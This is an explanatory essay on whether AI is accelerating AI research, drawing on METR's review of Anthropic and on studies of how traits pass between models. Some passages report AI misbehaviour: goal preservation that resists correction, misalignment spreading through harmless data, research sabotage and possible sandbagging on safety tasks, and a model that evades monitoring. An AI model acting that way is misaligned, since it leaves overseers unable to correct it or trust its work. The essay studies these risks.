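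The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, so AI may have caused it. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence of AI's effect.

So far, most of the help comes from AI assisting people. One researcher told METR, as Brinsa reports, that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI's help they now try far more. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that they thought could mean such contributions would come soon.

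Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but disputes its share. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, whereas Tadepalli is concerned with the compute used to test ideas. He uses a simple equation proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, from people and AI together, and C is compute for research and development. If AI doubles L while C stays the same, software improves 1.46 times as fast. If the laboratory doubles C as well, software improves twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add compute, because researchers who can test more ideas need more chips to test them on. He concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is in that case below 50%. The equation gives a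 similar answer if the 80% that METR attributes to AI came from labour and compute growing together, because labour would account for 55% of that 80%, or 44%.

One reply is that AI should be credited with the extra compute too, because Anthropic would have had less use for it without AI. That is a reasonable way to explain what caused the past year's progress. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for judging whether the loop could sustain itself, because a loop that needs more chips each cycle can run only as fast as the laboratory can get them. However, his argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and a record of how the company's research compute grew would be stronger evidence.

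### Did METR find anything that would slow the loop?

METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence that any would significantly hold back further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

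This finding matters for the next year but is little help in predicting the later stages of an explosion. In the substitution formula discussed earlier, doubling research labour on fixed compute makes progress 1.33 to 1.41 times as fast, whether or not there is a hard ceiling further ahead. A laboratory moving at twice its old pace is still in the range where the competing theories make almost the same prediction. Anthropic also redacted the details of METR's work on bottlenecks, so economists can't use it to estimate how easily labour replaces compute.

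### What the redactions mean for readers

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered.

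Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is plausible, but a company about to sell shares to the public would also have other reasons to control what people learn about its research.

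Some parts of the report therefore deserve more trust than others. Anyone can examine the AECI estimate and argue with it, as Ord did. The 80% attributed to AI is much harder to examine, because it depends on what is driving the speed-up, which Anthropic chose to withhold. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic left in. That may be true, but readers would then have to accept the conclusion on evidence they can't see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

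Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future, which gives it some incentive to soften its criticism.

Even so, the report is better evidence than a company's own announcement. METR had little reason to exaggerate, it saw data that outsiders normally don't, and it revised its earlier expectations. Greenblatt, who had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong.

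### The August risk report and what came after it

On the same day, METR published a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the public version of the risk report, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

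METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, according to Brinsa. METR thought the public report would have been more informative if it had put the speed-up at about two instead of below two. METR wrote that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

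In September Anthropic still found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. At about the same time, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. These statements are closer to METR's than they sound. If the overall pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. METR was also able to include models that Anthropic finished training in September and October, so its report updates the September finding more than it contradicts it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has passed the threshold of two years of progress in one.

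### What Anthropic's code figures measure

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged (accepted into the company's shared software) in May 2026. It also reports that each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

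The first figure is an even weaker measure of speed. If Claude writes 80% of the code but an engineer spends as long as before deciding what the code should do and checking the result, the software arrives no sooner.

The eightfold figure may still be informative. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what it implies for a researcher's total output. In all the models he tried, coding agents more than doubled that output, under standard economic assumptions and if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 (Kwa, 2026). He adds that some of his METR colleagues disagree and that no one else had checked the mathematics.

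Suppose, for example, that code and everything else a researcher does contribute equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of each. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. But if AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output doubles. The gain is smaller still if three-quarters of the extra experiments weren't worth running.

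Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

### How much research can AI do without help?

Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work largely from start to finish, with people supervising. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, projected from this trend that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

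An extrapolation from six months of data could easily be wrong, and the 26% comes from ratings by Claude models. The share also counts work without measuring its value. An agent could lead a quarter of a laboratory's projects because people give it the routine ones, or because the laboratory now starts small projects it would never have assigned to a person. In both cases the share would rise much faster than the pace of research.

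OpenAI's report of November 2026 gives a narrower measure, its agents' success rate without human help on research tasks lasting two to four hours. That rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results varied widely between kinds of work, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. An agent that is excellent at running experiments but bad at designing them could have the same average as one that is mediocre at both, but the two would speed up a laboratory differently.

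A 46% success rate can be very useful or barely useful, depending on how easily someone can check the results. If a quick test shows whether an attempt worked, two independent attempts have a 71% chance of producing at least one success. But if a project requires five such tasks in a row and nobody checks the steps, the chance that all five succeed is about 2%. Doubling the success rate raised that chance from less than 0.1%, but long unsupervised projects are still out of reach at this level of reliability.

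Test scores have the same limitation. GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed earlier OpenAI models at redesigning small processor cores, as an earlier section described, but the test supplied both the problem and a way to score the answers. In a laboratory, someone has to decide which problem is worth solving and how to recognise a good answer.

### When authors judged AI's answers to their own questions

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this harder kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Salvaggio cites this experiment, which used unpublished NeurIPS papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two papers, and the researchers who had written the originals judged the results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol.

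Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge a different answer harshly. But the study tests whether experts in the subject would accept the finished research, which most of the other figures don't measure.

METR's findings don't contradict it. They describe a company where people choose the questions and AI helps them test answers much faster. Such a company could double its pace even if every paper its agents wrote on their own were worthless. The rejected papers are better evidence against fully autonomous research than against acceleration, at least for mid-2026 models.

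### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

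METR has good reason to be careful, because developers in its best-known experiment badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, gave them 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

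The trial is now a poor guide to what AI can do, since much more capable agents have replaced the tools it tested, but it still gives reason to be cautious about self-reports. Waiting for a model takes less effort than writing code, so the time may feel shorter than it is. People also tend to remember when AI finished a task quickly and forget how long they spent correcting its mistakes.

METR raised similar problems in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. That report used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey did little to support it. The sample was small, the response options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could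 speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR described much the same situation that November.

Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, but even an accurate self-report can mislead because the gain may cover only part of their work. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, asks whether Anthropic would value having Claude as much as having staff who, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

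### From personal productivity to faster progress

The table puts the main measures side by side.

| Measure | Recent figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor at Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Whether the code is good or necessary |
| Productivity reported by Anthropic staff | 12 times the level without AI | Misjudgement, and time spent waiting for experiments |
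| OpenAI's unaided success on two-to-four-hour research tasks | 46%, up from 23% | The value of the tasks and the choice of what to work on |
| Growth of Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Messy tasks, and the cause of the growth |

These figures could all be correct, because they measure different stages of the same process. Suppose Anthropic's staff are 12 times as productive. In the equation that Tadepalli uses, 12 times the labour with the same compute for experiments makes software improve 3.9 times as fast. Models also improve through larger training runs. If half of the earlier growth in capability came from software and half from training compute, and training compute is still growing at its old rate, overall progress would now be about 2.5 times as fast.

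By the same reasoning, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. With no additional compute for experiments, this would take more than seven times the research labour, well above the fourfold gain that Redwood Research doubted earlier in the year. Either AI has become a far greater help since then, or extra research compute contributed to the speedup, or overall progress has sped up by less than a factor of two. The split between software and compute is a rough assumption, but any similar split leaves the same discrepancy.

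The index consists mostly of tasks that a program or a model can grade, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. It can also miss progress. Rodriguez notes that METR found little acceleration in mathematics scores, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Which of these could reveal a self-sustaining loop?

A self-improvement loop sustains itself on fixed hardware only if the returns to research are above 1. Code counts, task scores and the share of research that Claude leads could all rise even if they aren't, because these figures measure what AI contributes to research, not how much that contribution improves the next model.

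Growth in the capabilities index comes closest to showing a self-sustaining loop, since it measures what the research produces. But one doubling of the growth rate could come from a lasting speed-up that doesn't compound. If the loop were sustaining itself, the index would have to rise faster with each generation of models, by more than the laboratory's additional staff and chips could explain. METR has evidence of only one change in the rate, over a single year in which Anthropic was also hiring and using more compute.

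The polls could in principle supply the missing estimate of how much more research people get done when models improve slightly. Under Cunningham and colleagues' loose assumptions, a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch index would have to double research effort for the loop to keep itself going. Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity multiplier doubled, from about 6 to about 12, between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If the two models are less than 4.5 points apart and the staff are right about their own productivity, the loop has passed that threshold. An emoji poll can't establish that the staff are right, but Anthropic could find out by randomly giving some of its research teams the older model for a few weeks.

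## Why is a fast loop seen as a catastrophic risk?

People who call a fast loop catastrophic are worried about later generations of models, since the immediate effect would only be that a company's models get better sooner. They fear that developers would run out of time to check each model, that a developer with a slight lead would pull far ahead, and that models would pass their flaws on to their successors. The worst outcomes they describe are AI systems that pursue unintended aims and can no longer be stopped, or a small group that uses AI to take power over everyone else.

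### Less time to check each model

Suppose it takes six months to study whether a new kind of model is safe. If AI progresses four times as fast as before, developers make what used to be two years of progress during the study. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, they make what used to be one year of progress. Rodriguez adds that each cycle leaves less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build the next one.

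The same time pressure affects risks unrelated to self-improvement, such as job losses or misuse by authoritarian governments. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson, who says this period is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". It also quotes a warning in OpenAI's 2023 safety framework that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

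This part of the argument is mostly arithmetic, once one accepts that progress will speed up and that safety studies won't.

### Can a small lead become a large one?

Suppose one laboratory is three months behind another, and both double the efficiency of their software every year. If both then speed up equally, the gap is still three months, but those three months represent more progress.

| Pace of progress | Progress during a six-month study, at the old rate | Leader's software efficiency compared with the follower's |
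|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 months | 1.2 times |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 1.4 times |
| Four times as fast | 2 years | 2 times |
| Ten times as fast | 5 years | 5.7 times |

The gap grows this way only if the follower can't catch up by hiring the leader's staff, reading its research or training on its models' outputs. So far, the leading companies have stayed close. According to thezvi, Epoch AI's index put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra almost level. Over the preceding year, Anthropic had apparently been progressing at twice its earlier pace. The comparison excludes models that the companies have not released.

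A technical lead becomes power only if it lets the group that holds it do things that others can't prevent. Cyberattacks are a plausible example. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A group that was far ahead in this ability might break into its rivals' laboratories and its government's networks. But rivals with slightly weaker models could find and repair many of the same flaws, and ruling a country also takes people who follow orders. The claim that a lead would bring lasting control is therefore much more speculative than the arithmetic in the table.

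### Would a self-improving system keep its aims?

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. It describes several "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless their designers counteract them. One drive is to improve themselves. Another is to preserve their goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions share it.

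Suppose an AI that aims to prove theorems could build a successor whose only aim is to count to ten. The successor would fully achieve its own aim but prove no theorems, so the AI would reject the plan if it judged it by its present aim. If a laboratory had given the AI a slightly wrong aim, the same reasoning would lead the AI to resist having that aim corrected.

The argument that a self-improving system would protect its goals assumes that it judges the future by those goals. If it judged a successor only by how well the successor would satisfy its own goals, it would choose one that wanted only to count to ten, since that is easy to achieve. The argument also assumes that the system has a definite aim. In a talk on his paper, published by Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro said that realistic systems will have conflicting goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers when they can't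 do both. He expected self-improving systems to settle such conflicts by turning their preferences into a utility function. It isn't clear that today's language models have such consistent preferences to protect.

An AI may be unable to preserve its aims even if it has good reason to. It can copy its weights exactly, but a newly trained successor gets its aims from training, and nobody knows how to write an aim directly into a neural network. The AI would face the same alignment problem as its human developers, and Löb's theorem limits what it could prove about a successor that reasons as it does. A well-meaning AI could therefore build a dangerous successor by accident. The same problem might make an AI with bad aims hesitate to build a successor, because the successor might not share those aims.

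### Subliminal learning: traits hidden in unrelated data

Models can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect and called it *subliminal learning*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then used the numbers to fine-tune a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction. Afterwards, the student was more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

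Cloud and colleagues also found that student models became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). The teacher and student generally had to start from the same base model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, much like the pattern for "dust" that Lindsey injected into Claude. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift, and so the same preference for owls. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Their explanation also accounts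 for why the teacher and student must share a base model, since different models represent the same concept with different patterns.

Subliminal learning is fragile, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. For a layer with 16.8 million weights, a typical addition has about 65,000 numbers. Subliminal learning was strongest for additions of moderate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

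The effect also depended on the wording around the question. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standard introduction that called the student ChatGPT. When asked about its preferences, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same introduction, but in only 0.9% with an introduction that called it Qwen.

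Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training. This makes the effect less worrying for laboratories that retrain all of a model's weights, but doesn't rule it out. Some of Cloud and colleagues' strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't publish.

Student models may also pick up a topic without the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, November 2026) trained some students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and others on numbers from teachers that hated them. Asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat 42% of the time, students of cat-hating teachers 39%, and the original model 8%. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson. Students of crimson-loving teachers named it as a favourite in 65% of answers,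 compared with 3% for students of crimson-hating teachers.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the transfer of traits between models is weak early in pre-training and rises sharply later. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that synthetic examples of agents at work can also carry hidden traits, although it didn't test reinforcement learning.

### Can filtering the data stop misalignment from spreading?

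Askin and colleagues tested a setup closer to what laboratories do. They fine-tuned teacher models on harmful answers to a narrow kind of question, such as requests for medical advice, then used them to train student models on harmless prompts. In one method, the student copied the teacher's answers. In another, it matched the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. In the third, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher only scored each token.

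The table shows how often students based on Llama-3.1-8B later gave coherent but harmful answers. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| How the student learned | Trained on general prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Wrote its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |

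The bottom row is the most surprising, because these students never trained on text from the teacher. In a further test, the researchers removed harmful answers before they could affect training, and the students became just as misaligned. Inspecting the training data therefore isn't enough to show that a successor is safe, since a harmful teacher can make a student misaligned through harmless text. But these results may not apply to a successor that a laboratory builds from scratch, because Askin and colleagues trained these models with LoRA too, and each student started from the same model as its teacher.

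The same process can also correct misaligned students. When Askin and colleagues gave such students an aligned teacher, their harmful answers fell to nearly the original rate. Amjith and colleagues identified the hidden trait in almost all their students from the changes in the students' weights, without seeing the training data. A laboratory might use such a method to check a successor before letting it work on the next one.

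### When a model does the research badly

A model that works on its successor could also introduce flaws directly, in ways that might look like ordinary work. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model could change test results, write unsuitable training data, put security holes in research software or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment.

According to thezvi, OpenAI reported in 2026 that its model Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks framed as research to make AI more capable. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said they had no evidence that the difference was strategic, and that the model may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly.

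### Reasons to expect less danger

Progress inside a laboratory may affect the rest of the world slowly. A drug that AI designs still needs clinical trials, hospitals need time to adopt new tools, and courts and regulators keep to their own schedules. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a possible future in which automated research makes progress much faster but most people hardly notice, as a bystander might not notice whether a passing car is going 200 or 300 miles an hour. At the other extreme, it describes automated research leading to a fundamentally different kind of AI, and it says that nobody knows which to expect.

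Slow adoption protects well against sudden job losses, which depend on employers buying and using the systems, but it does little to stop a cyberattack or a model that tampers with its successor's training, because these can happen without any customers.

People also remain in control of research at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express, and can reject a bad change if they have time to find it. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week reviewing 100 code changes, or half an hour on each. If AI helps the laboratory produce eight times as many changes, the team has less than four minutes for each in the same 50 hours. AI reviewers could help, but they may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Reviewers also rely on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, thezvi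 reports.

Automation can also speed up safety research, as Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers suggest. If the six-month study also ran four times faster, it would take six weeks, and AI would advance during it by only six months of progress at the old rate. But if half of the study consisted of observing how people use the model over three months, that half could not be sped up. The study would take 3.75 months, during which AI would advance by 15 months of progress at the old rate. Automation therefore helps safety research most where computers can both do and check the work.

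### The thresholds that companies set

AI companies have defined levels of capability at which they promise extra precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two such levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI R&D. One sign of this would be that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

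In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The company's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. thezvi lists five tests that OpenAI used:

- finding out why real OpenAI research experiments had failed
- writing small programs that run faster on an OpenAI chip
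- cutting the time needed to train a small language model
- improving a trained model at a particular task, with limited time and compute
- training models for machine-learning competitions

These tests cover much of the engineering in AI research but little of the work of choosing what to study. thezvi considers them adequate when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. A High rating doesn't prevent a release, and OpenAI put the model on sale with stronger monitoring. OpenAI calls it the first such model it has released *externally*, so an internal model could have reached that level earlier.

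Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez says that by the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it was still below the threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read METR's November report and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. The company has since agreed.

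METR's estimate is too imprecise to show whether a company has passed a threshold of exactly two, and the answer also depends on whether AI alone has to cause the doubling. A company that waits for clear proof before taking precautions will probably take them late.

Some precautions apply before any such proof. OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

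Public reporting could let outsiders judge whether companies are keeping to their thresholds. METR's assessment was a step towards this, despite Anthropic's redactions. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress use its legal powers to demand the full report, and thezvi supports the idea. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported that Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, thinks now is the time to prepare.

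### Should companies slow down?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in his essay *An Alien Mind*, according to OpenAI's summary.

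The argument for slowing down is that it would give safety studies time to finish before their results were out of date. But a company that paused for long on its own could lose its lead to a less careful rival.

A joint agreement would avoid this, but its members would have to trust one another or find a way to check compliance. Outsiders can count a company's chips more easily than they can see what it does with them, and they can't detect a better algorithm until someone uses it. If chip production continued during a pause, progress might jump when the pause ended. A slowdown would delay benefits such as new medicines, and today's leading companies might use it to keep newcomers out.

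A narrower approach is to slow only the feedback, as Anthropic does with its 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve later ones. If each generation takes four months, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, but if AI had cut the cycle to one week, the same wait would triple it. The rule would slow development only slightly now and limit the loop most when it was fastest, though 14 days is far too short for a six-month safety study.
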